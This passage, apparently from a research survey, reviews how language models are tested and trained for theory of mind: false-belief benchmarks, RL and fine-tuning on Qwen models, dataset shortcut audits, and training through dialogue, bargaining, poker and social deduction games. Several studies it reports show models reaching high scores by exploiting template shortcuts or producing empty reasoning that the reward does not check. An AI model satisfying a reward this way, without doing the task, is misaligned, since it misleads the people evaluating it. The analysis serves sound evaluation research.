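In the first test, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each may contain apples, oranges or both. The character has beliefs about the contents and may dislike one of the fruits. Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o which container the character would open for all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and preferences. Its answers agreed better with a rule-based model of human judgement that weighs beliefs, desires and effort than with simpler models that left out one or more of these. This is the evidence that GPT-4o was coherent, but the test is not hard, because the box is the right answer 85% of the time.

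The second test used the same structure at a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes, another starts in 90, and the character has beliefs about their genres. A system with an abstract theory should treat the early film like the nearby box, but GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48. When GPT-4o had to infer mental states from a character's actions, the correlation between settings was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires.

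The low correlation for actions is open to challenge, because waiting an extra 85 minutes is a much bigger nuisance than walking 50 steps, and a sensible person might predict different behaviour in the two settings. The third test avoids this objection by comparing GPT-4o only with itself, within one setting. It checks whether the beliefs and desires that GPT-4o infers from an action would lead it to predict that same action. They often didn't, even though any explanation that produced the action counted as correct. GPT-4o's predictions of behaviour therefore seem to have been inconsistent with its explanations.

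Muchovej and colleagues expected other language models to do no better. But they tested only one model, from before step-by-step reasoning became common, so their result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It does show that a model can score well on benchmarks without a unified theory.

### What reasoning training adds

Many newer models are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, usually on mathematics and code, and reason at length before answering. According to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, their better scores on theory of mind tasks come mainly from using existing abilities more reliably, with little sign of new social reasoning.

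The argument starts from a 2025 finding by Yang Yue and colleagues that this kind of training mostly helps a model find solutions that it could already reach before. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 30% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

If the model takes the successful path 30% of the time, training it to take that path every time would raise its score to 100%, even though it could already take that path before training.

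Claude's results fit this account. Excluding the two alterations that nearly everyone failed, Claude scored 100% on Ullman-style stories when it reasoned first and 70% when it didn't. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes a misleading label himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the label. When the experimenters asked why, it corrected itself and explained that Jake had just packed the box.

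However, Claude with its reasoning turned off is not the same as Claude before reasoning training. The paper acknowledges this and suggests comparing trained models with their original versions over many attempts. On false-belief questions, this comparison would also require grading the reasoning, because with only two possible locations, a model that guesses will almost certainly be right at least once in ten tries.

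Other evidence suggests that reasoning doesn't always make models more robust. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on three benchmarks and found no consistent advantage for the reasoning models. Among the 17 models Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, those trained to reason did better overall than those with only pretraining, but were even more sensitive to the word "thinks".

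*Reasoning Promotes Robustness* itself reproduces benchmark results that show a similar problem. As OpenAI's o3-mini put more effort into reasoning, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false-belief questions but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true-belief questions, leaving its average at 64%. The extra reasoning had only made it more inclined to assume that characters were mistaken. The larger o1 did improve with more effort, from 37% to 49% on true-belief questions, with little change on false-belief ones. More reasoning can therefore make a model more reliable or strengthen a shortcut, and a test with only false-belief questions will not show the difference.

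### Separating new ability from old

Pretraining is a confound for every experiment that teaches theory of mind to a language model or looks for it in groups of models. A model that scores higher after training may have learned to represent beliefs, become better at using an ability from pretraining, or adopted a shortcut. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reports that shortcuts can solve many existing tests. The same doubt applies to language-model agents that begin to model their opponents over a series of poker hands.

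In the inspection game, a prompt raised GPT-4.1's payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, about the human level, without changing the model's weights. If the same rise had followed fine-tuning or many games against other agents, it would have looked like learning. Before claiming that training created an ability, experimenters should therefore test how well the model does before the training, with a good prompt and several attempts.

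Testing whether theory of mind can be taught also requires a comparison group. Rivière and colleagues found that general-purpose fine-tuning after pretraining markedly improved the 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on the hardest passages, which involve a false belief but don't use the word "thinks". They measured word probabilities both before and after fine-tuning, so the model can't have improved just by learning how to answer questions. A model trained on false-belief stories might gain as much from the fine-tuning itself as from the stories, and measuring that gain requires a copy trained for equally long on unrelated material.

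Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose pretraining a model on text with all the standard false-belief stories removed. If the model still passed the tests, it could not have done so by copying the plot of those stories. But it would still have learned from novels, court reports and gossip, in which people are often wrong about things.

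## Teaching language models with theory-of-mind questions

The most direct way to teach a language model theory of mind is to give it thousands of questions about what characters believe and reward it for right answers. Several teams have done this since 2025, and their models' scores rose steeply on the kinds of question the models had practised. The teams disagree about what the models learned. Three of the teams trained small models from the same open family, Qwen2.5, so most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in their training questions and tests.

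### The question sets

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to generate stories that test higher orders of belief. In a typical story, five characters enter a room that contains an object. They leave one at a time, and each may move the object before going. In half of the stories, characters also lie to each other about where it is. The questions range from where the object really is to fourth-order ones such as "Where does Ann think Dora thinks Bob thinks Carl thinks the pear is?"

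In 2023, GPT-4 got just under 60% of these questions right and did worse on higher-order ones. It often seemed to answer a simpler question than the one it had been asked. About 60% of its fourth-order answers matched its first-order answer for the same story, when only 22% should have.

Hi-ToM is one of five question sets that matter most here:

| Dataset | Material | What the questions ask |
|---|---|---|
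| Hi-ToM | Stories built from a template | Where characters think an object is, up to the fourth order |
| ExploreToM | Stories that Sclar's program selected because models got them wrong | Where characters think things are or will look for them |
| FANToM | Conversations that people join and leave | Who knows what was said while they were away |
| OpenToM | Stories by a language model about characters with likes and dislikes | Where characters think an object is, and how they feel about its being moved |
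| ToMATO | Conversations between language models playing roles | What the speakers believe, want, feel, intend and know |

### How a model learns from its own answers

Where these three studies use supervised fine-tuning, the examples give the right answers without any reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model must write its own reasoning and then an answer, each between a pair of markers. It makes several attempts at every question, and a simple program scores them.

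Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, gave one point for the correct format and took one away for a wrong format. They gave two more points for a right answer, and took two away if the answer or the format was wrong. An attempt could therefore score 3 (all correct), −1 (correct format, wrong answer) or −3 (wrong format). The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

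advantage = score of this attempt − average score of all attempts at the question

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts in the correct format and four have the right answer. The average score is (4 × 3 − 12 × 1) / 16 = 0, so each right attempt has an advantage of 3 and each wrong one an advantage of −1. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The full algorithm also rescales the advantages and limits how much a single update can change the model.

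The program doesn't check whether the reasoning makes sense, so a model that writes nonsense and then names the right container gets the same reward as one that has carefully tracked everyone's beliefs.

### High scores with little reasoning

Lu and colleagues trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions, 2,000 from the Hi-ToM program and 1,200 from ExploreToM. They kept all fourth-order questions out of the training data and used 600 of them as a test. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

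| Model | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 |
| 3 billion | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| 7 billion | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 |
| 7 billion, long-text version | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 |

GPT-4o, a far larger model, scored 46.2% on the same questions. But the smaller models hardly seemed to reason. As the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the original Hi-ToM questions rose from 41% to 79%, its responses became 88% shorter. In one example, the smallest model copied the words "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions, and then gave the right answer to a fourth-order question. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse".

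The long-text 7-billion-parameter model continued to write out who had seen what. To test whether this reasoning was useful, Lu and colleagues gave it to another model, GPT-4o-mini, whose score rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. GPT-4o-mini still scored 77.3% when they removed the final sentence of the reasoning, which usually contained the answer. This is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it looks, because the earlier sentences can also reveal the answer. In one example from the paper, the model states three times before its conclusion where the last-named character thinks the object is, and that location is the answer to the question.

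Models trained with supervised fine-tuning wrote out no reasoning, but they did about as well as those trained with reinforcement learning, and often better. Lu and colleagues concluded that models may be able to pass theory-of-mind tests without simulating anyone's mental states. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered the models' scores on school mathematics problems almost to zero, while reinforcement learning left those scores nearly unchanged.

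### Gains that stayed with the training questions

Lu and colleagues' models also improved on ToMi, an older set of false-belief stories that they had not trained on. However, a program generated ToMi's stories from much the same kind of template as Hi-ToM's. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) ran a harder test of transfer. They used reinforcement learning to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on every combination of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, producing seven models. They tested each on OpenToM, which none of the models had trained on. The table shows the percentage scores of four of these models and of the untrained Qwen2.5.

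| Trained on | Hi-ToM | ExploreToM | FANToM | OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but told to reason step by step | 44.4 | 57.5 | 27.0 | 59.2 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 56.9 | 18.5 | 59.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 85.1 | 14.5 | 60.0 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 54.4 | 91.5 | 59.9 |
| All three | 81.2 | 81.1 | 92.0 | 59.4 |

Every model learned the sets it was trained on, while the seven scores on OpenToM stayed between 56.9% and 61.8%. Training on one set often lowered the score on another.

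Training did not even help the models answer new kinds of questions about familiar material. After training on FANToM, a model could say whether a person had a false belief about a conversation. But when Sarangi and Salam asked it to list everyone who knew a fact, it scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%.

Their strangest results are for different orders of belief. They trained additional models on only some orders of Hi-ToM questions and tested them on all four orders.

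| Orders in training | First-order score | Second-order score | Third-order score | Fourth-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

A model that reasons through nested beliefs should do worse with each extra layer, or at least no better. But the model trained on first-, second- and third-order questions did best on fourth-order questions, which it had never seen, and worst on first-order ones. Training on fourth-order questions alone nearly halved the first-order score. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the models were exploiting regularities in the template.

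A revised version, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), has a similar conclusion. It adds that scores on unfamiliar tests sometimes improved, but at unpredictable points during training, and the improvement on one test did not extend to others.

### The shortcut in Hi-ToM

Zhong, Lai and colleagues found the same reversal in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. Their model got more than 95% of third- and fourth-order Hi-ToM questions right but only 89.5% of first- and second-order ones, and its reasoning was incoherent. When they examined the questions by hand, they found a rule that gives the right answer 99% of the time on the two highest orders. The rule is to name the place where the object was when the outermost character in the question left the room.

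A short story in the style of Hi-ToM shows how it works:

1. Ann, Bob, Carl, Dora and Eve enter the kitchen. The pear is in the box.
2. Ann moves the pear to the jar and leaves.
3. Bob leaves without touching it.
4. Carl moves the pear to the basket and leaves.
5. Dora moves the pear to the drawer and leaves.
6. Eve leaves without touching it.

There are two ways to answer the question "Where does Ann think Dora thinks Bob thinks Carl thinks the pear is?" One is to work through all four minds. Ann saw the pear go into the jar and nothing after that, so as far as she knows, nobody has moved it. She therefore expects Carl to think it is in the jar, Bob to think that Carl thinks so, and so on. But Dora, Bob and Carl don't affect the answer, so a shorter way is to notice that the question starts with Ann and that the pear was in the jar when she left.

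If "outermost" means the first character named, though, the rule can't be quite right. For the question "Where does Dora think Ann thinks the pear is?", it gives the drawer, where the pear was when Dora left. But Dora had watched Ann leave while the pear was in the jar, so the correct answer is the jar. The rule fails in the same way on the example story that Lu and colleagues print. In all these cases, the correct answer is where the object was when whichever named character left first went out. The rule that Zhong and colleagues tested was probably closer to this.

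This version would also explain why higher-order questions turn out to be easier than lower-order ones. A fourth-order question names four of the five characters, so if the program picks them at random, there is an 80% chance that they include the first one to leave. A model could therefore get at least 80% of these questions right by always answering with the object's location when the first character left. For first-order questions, which name one character, this shortcut is guaranteed to work only 20% of the time, though it also works when nobody moves the object. A model trained only on fourth-order questions would be expected to learn the shortcut and then do badly on first-order ones, as Sarangi and Salam's did.

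Private lies have a similar effect. If Bob privately tells Ann a lie that she believes, it changes where she thinks the pear is. But a fourth-order question always names at least two people who never heard the lie, so the lie usually doesn't change the answer.

The rule gives right answers because of what happens in Hi-ToM's stories, not how they are worded. Characters see everything until they leave, and nobody secretly watches afterwards. In the version of the Sally-Anne story where Sally secretly watches through the window, Sally thinks that Anne thinks the marble is in the box, while Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket. The rule ignores the order of the names, so it gives "basket" both times and gets the first wrong. A model that has learned the rule has therefore learned something true about Hi-ToM's stories but little about belief.

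### Auditing the datasets

Zhong and colleagues then checked eight datasets for shortcuts. They showed a language model a sample of questions with answers and asked it to propose rules that might solve them without any reasoning about minds. They turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. They flagged a dataset if any rule beat both random guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. In a second check, they looked for statistical links between right answers and superficial features, such as an option's length or how many words it shared with the story.

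Four datasets failed: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi. These are some of the rules they found:

- In ExploreToM, questions that ask for a room make up 58% of the total. Naming the only room in the story, or the most prominent one, is right 98% of the time. For the remaining questions, naming the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. Together the two rules score 87%.
- In ToMi, if a question contains the word "really" or "now", the answer is almost always the last container in the story.
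- In one type of FANToM question with two options, if one option says that the text "does not provide" the information, the other option is always right.

OpenToM, ToMATO and two datasets that include video, MMToM and MuMA-ToM, passed. Questions about where things are, or where someone thinks they are, were the most vulnerable, because a model can often answer them by tracking where objects are and when people leave. This is a problem for the field, since false-belief questions about locations have been its standard test for forty years. Questions about intentions were more robust.

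The studies by Lu's and Sarangi's teams used only flagged datasets for training. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of such data by training the 7-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM with reinforcement learning. Its score on ExploreToM rose from 62.0% to 94.3%, while its score on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to 35.3%. A language model rated the logical consistency of its reasoning at 4.5 out of 10 before training and 1.0 afterwards.

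### Training on cleaner questions

Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison of training methods on the four datasets that had passed. They also included two prompting methods, which guide the model through the problem without changing its weights. SimToM has the model rewrite the story to include only what the relevant character knows, then answer from that version. AutoToM has the model propose several possible mental states for the character and weigh them, as in Bayes' rule, by how well they fit what the character saw and did. The table shows accuracy in percent for the 7-billion-parameter models. MMToM requires a model that can process video.

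| Method | OpenToM | ToMATO | MMToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.4 | 67.5 | 45.0 |
| SimToM | 49.7 | Not reported | 50.6 |
| AutoToM | 56.9 | Not reported | 56.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1 | 87.9 | 74.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 78.7 | 87.1 | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 89.1 | 90.0 | 83.3 |

Training helped far more than prompting. Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning only when the model reasoned before it answered. On OpenToM, both methods scored 95.0% on first-order location and multi-step questions. On second-order ones, reinforcement learning scored 87.7% and supervised fine-tuning scored 77.3%.

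This is the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found. Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts, since reasoning adds nothing if a crude rule answers nearly every question. Their own results on ExploreToM support this explanation, because reinforcement learning with reasoning came last of the three training methods there, though only by about two points.

The two teams also chose different learning rates, which set how far each update moves the model's weights. Lu and colleagues used a rate 20 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning, whereas Zhong and colleagues used one 20 times higher for reinforcement learning. These choices could explain some of the difference in ranking.

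Neither team trained a model on written examples of good reasoning. Zhong and colleagues left this out because such examples are expensive to produce, so their comparison can't show whether a model needs reinforcement learning to reason well about beliefs or could learn to do it just as well by imitating good examples.

The reasoning their model learned to write does seem to help. When they gave it to the untrained model without the final answer, that model's score on OpenToM rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. About half of the trained model's remaining genuine mistakes came from losing track of whose belief the question was about, for instance by treating a second-order question as a first-order one. Adding a reward for correctly naming who held the thought and what or whom it was about raised the OpenToM score slightly, to 90.6%.

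### The counterfactual test

A dataset can pass the audit and still contain shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Zhong and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 reverse the right answers by making small changes to the stories, such as replacing "likes" with "dislikes". A model that relies on the general look of a story will tend to repeat its old answer.

On the altered OpenToM stories, the model trained only on answers with supervised fine-tuning dropped from 83.1% to 66.0%, and the model trained using reinforcement learning with reasoning dropped from 89.1% to 81.2%. Although OpenToM had passed the audit, the supervised model had relied heavily on cues that didn't determine the answer.

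These scores also set a lower limit on how often a model got both versions of a story right. Out of 100 stories, the model trained by reinforcement learning got about 89 originals right and about 19 altered versions wrong. It must therefore have got both versions right for at least 89 − 19 = 70 stories, which is 79% of the 89. The same calculation gives 59% for supervised fine-tuning.

This is the best evidence so far that direct teaching can produce more than a shortcut, because the trained model usually responds to the detail that determines the answer. But the altered stories come from the dataset the model trained on and have the same kinds of characters and questions.

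### How far the training transfers

Zhong and colleagues also gave their models tests that were less like the training questions. Each row of the table shows one of these tests.

| Trained on | Tested on | No training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | OpenToM stories moved to hospitals, museums and airports | 46.3 | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| First-order OpenToM questions | Second-order OpenToM questions | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
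| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |

Changing the setting made almost no difference to the model trained by reinforcement learning. Its second-order result is more impressive, because it gained nearly 29 points on second-order questions after being trained only on first-order ones. It remained much better at first-order questions (95.0%), so the result does not show the reversal seen in Hi-ToM. However, both kinds of question used the same stories and answer format, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with OpenToM.

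The last two rows are the best test of whether the model learned a general ability, and Zhong and colleagues present them as a success. But the gain on ToMATO, which asks about conversations, was only 2.9 points. In Sarangi and Salam's study, telling the untrained Qwen model to reason step by step raised its OpenToM score by 3.9 points. Reinforcement learning scored well above supervised fine-tuning on ToMATO, mainly because supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's score by nearly 11 points.

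The gain on ExploreToM was larger, at nine points. But Zhong and colleagues had themselves flagged ExploreToM, and two crude rules score 87% on it, compared with the trained model's 71%. A model could gain nine points by becoming slightly more inclined to name the last container mentioned. The gain may be genuine, but it is weak evidence that the model improved at theory of mind.

The studies conflict much less than their titles suggest. Zhong and colleagues' 89.1% on OpenToM and Sarangi and Salam's 57 to 62% measure different things, because Zhong's team trained its model on 2,800 OpenToM questions and Sarangi and Salam trained theirs on none. When both teams tested a model on an unfamiliar dataset without known shortcuts, they found similar changes, of 2.9 points in one case and between −2.3 and 2.6 in the other. Cleaner data and reasoning help a model handle the kind of question it was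 trained on more soundly, but so far they have done little for other kinds.

### Larger models and video

Most of these models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and a larger one might learn something more general from the same questions. *ZenGen* (2026) describes how newer Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters were trained. The team combined reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, which the earlier comparisons had lacked. They also checked the practice questions for shortcuts by removing the story, the question or the answer options, and repaired any item a model could still answer correctly.

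Training raised the models' average scores on five tests by 4.3 to 7.8 points. The best of these models, with 27 billion parameters, averaged 79.8%, compared with 75.5% before training and 78.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It improved by ten points on a test of emotional understanding and by five on Hi-ToM, but by less than one point on FANToM and on ToMBench, a broad set of theory-of-mind questions. The team wrote some of the practice questions in the style of existing tests, so even these gains may not mean that the models would do better on very different questions.

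Hi-ToM is also still used as a test in *ZenGen* and *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored 77.9% on it, while Lu and colleagues' smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had scored 81.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The two teams didn't run the test in exactly the same way, and the smaller model's higher score isn't good evidence that it understands people better.

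Training on video has produced similar results. Hou, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reality vs Counterfactual*, trained a model to infer people's goals, beliefs and next actions from first-person videos. Their version of reinforcement learning encourages the model to use the order of a person's actions and the causes behind them. It raised the model's score by 30 points on the kind of material used in training and by two points on other material. These scores were 5.8 and five points higher, respectively, than with ordinary GRPO, so ordinary GRPO must have lowered the model's score on unfamiliar material by about three points.

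Bigger models and better rewards may improve transfer, but these tests would still measure only literal theory of mind, a limit Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. Training a model to answer questions about where Ann thinks the pear is doesn't require it to choose what to tell her or whether to trust her, as training through dialogue or games would.

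## Training language models through interaction

Conversations and games have no answer key, unlike a question about where Ann thinks the pear is, so a model trained through interaction learns from what happens after it speaks or moves, such as a deal, a defeat or a judge's score. This training could teach functional theory of mind directly, because a model that adapts to its co-player should get more reward. But the results are hard to interpret, because a model can also get more reward for reasons unrelated to minds, such as making fewer illegal moves.

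Designers vary widely in how much mentalizing they build into this training. Their methods range from requiring the model to write down what its partner is thinking before it speaks to rewarding it only for winning.

### Choosing mental states for their usefulness

Sotopia is a social simulation in which language models play characters with private goals. In one scenario, two friends are camping in the cold with only one blanket. One friend wants to keep it and the other wants to share it. After the conversation, another language model scores how far each character achieved its goal (0 to 10), how the conversation affected their relationship (−5 to 5) and how much they learned (0 to 10).

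Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, used Sotopia scenarios to train a dialogue agent called ToMA. Each training example began with a scenario, the characters' goals and at most four turns of conversation, and the procedure had five steps:

1. The model wrote two hypotheses about the characters' mental states. Each covered at least three of five categories: beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and knowledge.
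2. For each hypothesis, it wrote two possible replies, which made four pairs of hypothesis and reply.
3. The model continued the conversation from each pair with a larger partner model for up to four more turns.
4. A judge model scored how well both characters had achieved their goals. The researchers kept every pair with an average score of at least 9, or the best pair if none scored that high.
5. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to write the selected hypotheses and replies.

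The table shows average goal scores over 450 test conversations, in which the same model played both characters.

| Version | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.25 | 7.26 | 6.11 |
| Untrained, but told to write mental states first | 5.93 | 7.30 | 6.67 |
| Fine-tuned on replies only | 6.60 | 7.43 | 6.88 |
| Fine-tuned on mental states only | 6.69 | 7.46 | 6.46 |
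| Fine-tuned on both (ToMA) | 6.84 | 7.67 | 7.48 |

The version fine-tuned on replies alone is the best comparison, because it also learned from successful conversations. ToMA scored 0.24 points higher than this version in both Qwen models and 0.60 higher in Llama. The Qwen differences are small, given that goal scores had a standard deviation of 0.13 across repeated runs. On the 14 hardest scenarios, however, ToMA led by 0.62 to 0.83 points in all three models.

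Some of the benefit required no fine-tuning. On the hard scenarios, simply telling the 7-billion-parameter model to write down mental states raised its relationship score from 0.58 to 2.17. Fine-tuning on replies alone raised it only to 1.36, and ToMA scored 2.33. The model could apparently already consider its partner's feelings but needed a prompt to do so.

Hwang and colleagues selected hypotheses for their usefulness and did not check whether they were true. They say they were not trying to recover a single correct mental state. A hypothesis that the partner would welcome a compromise can lead to a good conversation even if the partner is bluffing. They also based selection on the average of both characters' scores, which favours any hypothesis that leads to a generous offer.

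After training, 78.2% of the smallest model's hypotheses were about its partner rather than its own character, up from 71.9%. Hwang and colleagues take this as a sign that ToMA is better at inferring others' mental states, but the figure doesn't measure whether the hypotheses were correct.

ToMA's advantage was also less consistent when its partner was a different model. In the hard scenarios, the two characters' average goal score usually improved, but ToMA's own score didn't always. With an untrained partner of the same size, the 7-billion-parameter ToMA scored 4.34 on its own goals, about the same as the 4.35 scored by the untrained model with the mental-state prompt. With a 32-billion-parameter partner, ToMA scored 4.14 and the prompted model scored 3.77.

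### A guess, an action and a prediction

Another way to judge a guess about a co-player is to check whether it predicts what the co-player does next. *EpiAgent* (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded in training for guesses that passed this test. The agent, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, learned two games separately. In one, a buyer and a seller bargain over an item. The other is five rounds of Kuhn poker, a form of poker with a three-card deck.

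Each player receives a private persona that lasts for the whole game. Bargainers are patient, balanced or urgent. Poker players are balanced, aggressive, conservative or "calling stations", who hardly ever fold. On each turn, the agent goes through three steps:

1. **Guess.** The model reads the history of the game and writes down which persona it thinks its co-player has. In bargaining, it also estimates the co-player's target price and limit.
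2. **Action.** It chooses a move, with its guess included in the prompt.
3. **Prediction.** Once the co-player has responded, the same model calculates how probable that response was if the guess was right.

The third step provides the reward for the guess:

prediction reward = log p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, z, ẑ)

Here oₜ₊₁ is what the agent observes next, hₜ is the history so far, aₜ is the agent's action, z is its own private information and ẑ is its guess about the co-player's. Dividing the result by the length of the observation keeps long replies from automatically scoring worse.

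Suppose the agent bets and its co-player folds. If the model estimates that a conservative player would fold 60% of the time and a calling station 10% of the time, the guess "conservative" scores log 0.6 ≈ −0.51 and "calling station" scores log 0.1 ≈ −2.30. Training then makes "conservative" the more likely guess after similar histories. This requires no label for the co-player's real persona, whereas most of the small networks needed labels to learn about beliefs. The method is close to Cuzzolin's proposal to train on the difference between predicted and observed behaviour.

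Guessing and acting depend on each other, because the agent learns to guess from the games it plays and chooses its moves partly by its guesses. Training therefore alternates between them. For ten updates, the model learns only from the prediction reward. For the next ten, it learns to maximise

game reward + α × entropy of its actions

Entropy measures how varied the agent's choices are, and α sets how strongly training rewards that variety. The entropy term discourages the agent from settling on a few moves while its guesses are still poor. Training then returns to the guesses and continues this cycle for about 120 updates. The model plays both sides throughout, using the same weights for guesses and actions.

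The agent's performance depended heavily on how often training switched. In one poker test, it earned an average reward of 0.181 when training switched every ten updates, but only 0.041 with a switch every five and 0.039 with a switch every fifteen.

### What the belief training added

*EpiAgent* also reports results for a version that still wrote a guess before each action but learned only from the action stage. In bargaining, a reward of 0 means a deal at the player's limit (or no deal), and 1 means a deal at its target price. Averaged over five kinds of opponent, the full agent scored 0.321 and the version without belief training scored 0.204. In poker, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the averages were 0.091 and 0.031.

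These averages cover only one seat in each game, the seller in bargaining and the player who starts in poker. The poker result is also weak. The version without belief training did better than the full agent against one of the five opponents, and excluding games against *EpiAgent* itself halves the full agent's lead from 0.060 to 0.030.

The belief intervention provides more direct evidence. The team replaced the fully trained agent's guess of its co-player's persona with either a random persona or the true one. The table shows the agent's average reward against an opponent that reasons before acting but has no extra training.

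| Belief about the co-player | Bargaining, as buyer | Bargaining, as seller | Poker, moving second | Poker, moving first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.009 | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| Learned | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| True | 0.197 | 0.506 | 0.232 | 0.195 |

In every seat, the agent did best with the true persona and worst with a random one. Its actions therefore depended on its stated belief, unlike those of the rock-paper-scissors players that predicted "rock" and then ignored the prediction. The learned guesses closed 72% to 80% of the performance gap between random and true personas in three of the four seats, but only 23% for the seller.

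The seller's results also suggest that belief training did more than improve the guesses. Against this same opponent, the version without belief training earned 0.302 as seller, while the full agent earned 0.406 even with a random persona. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on an accurate persona. The same weights handle both stages, so practice at predicting replies may have directly made the model a better bargainer.

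The pattern was different against the poker player who moves first. Replacing the agent's guess with a random persona lowered its reward by 0.081, so the agent was using its guesses, but belief training had raised its reward by only 0.026. The model may have been able to make useful guesses before this training. Both differences are uncertain because the agent's reward in this pairing had a standard deviation of 0.09.

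The team measured the guesses before, during and after training. The agent identified its opponent's persona more often as training went on, but only for the personas and games used in training. The prompt names and describes all the personas, so the agent is choosing among three or four options. A persona is also a habit of play, like the strategies in the mixed pool, rather than a belief. The agent itself forms only first-order beliefs.

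The prediction reward also had unusually favourable conditions. During training, the co-player was the same model acting out the same descriptions, so the model's idea of an "urgent" buyer was a good guide to how that buyer would behave, though it may be a poor guide to how people behave. The agent also states a belief before it acts only because its designers made that a separate step. The results show that a small model can learn to use this step better, but not that it would start forming beliefs about others without being asked.

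### Rewarding the right suspicion

Social deduction games seem well suited to teaching theory of mind. A few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the others have to find them through discussion, so everyone has to consider who knows what and who is lying. The rules also determine who has won, so there is no need for a judge model.

It is hard to tell from a single win or loss which of many messages helped. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added two training signals to a game based on *Among Us*, in which crewmates must identify an imposter who is killing them. To teach listening, they trained crewmates to name the imposter after each message. To teach speaking, they rewarded messages that made other crewmates more certain of the imposter's identity, which they measured by asking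 every crewmate between messages whom it would vote for.

Crewmates trained this way won about twice as often as those trained with standard reinforcement learning. The speaking reward depends directly on what others believe, which is rare in this research. However, a speaker could learn by trial and error which messages are persuasive without representing its listeners' beliefs. The game also supplied the imposter's identity as a label, so the listening part of the training was direct teaching.

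*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards for winning with rewards for inference. Training with only a reward for winning was erratic across six games. In Werewolf, where villagers try to identify the werewolves among them, the trained player's win rate peaked at about 88% but ended at 38%. In Avalon, a similar game of secret loyalties, the win rate rose from about 23% to 39%.

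Rewarding correct guesses about hidden roles worked better. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had to identify which side each player was on from partial game records. Its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. It improved most on later stages of a game, when there was more evidence to combine. But these scores come from the task it was trained on, so they have the same limitation as the gains from false-belief questions.

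Rewarding wins gave poor results except for one role in Avalon, the Assassin. In this game, a good player called Merlin knows who the evil players are but must hide this. If the evil team fails its missions, its Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin. Zhang and colleagues trained models that each always played one role and rewarded them only for winning. The Assassin improved steadily, while results for Merlin, Servant and Minion were much more erratic.

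The Assassin's victory often depends on a single inference about which player knows something the others don't. This is expected from the formal models, in which learning about a co-player is useful only if it can change a decision. The Assassin's messages also became shorter. It tended to agree briefly with whatever the others proposed and save its effort for the final choice. It may have worked out who was acting on secret knowledge or found a surface cue that gives Merlin away. Its win rate is consistent with either explanation.

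### Rewarding only the win

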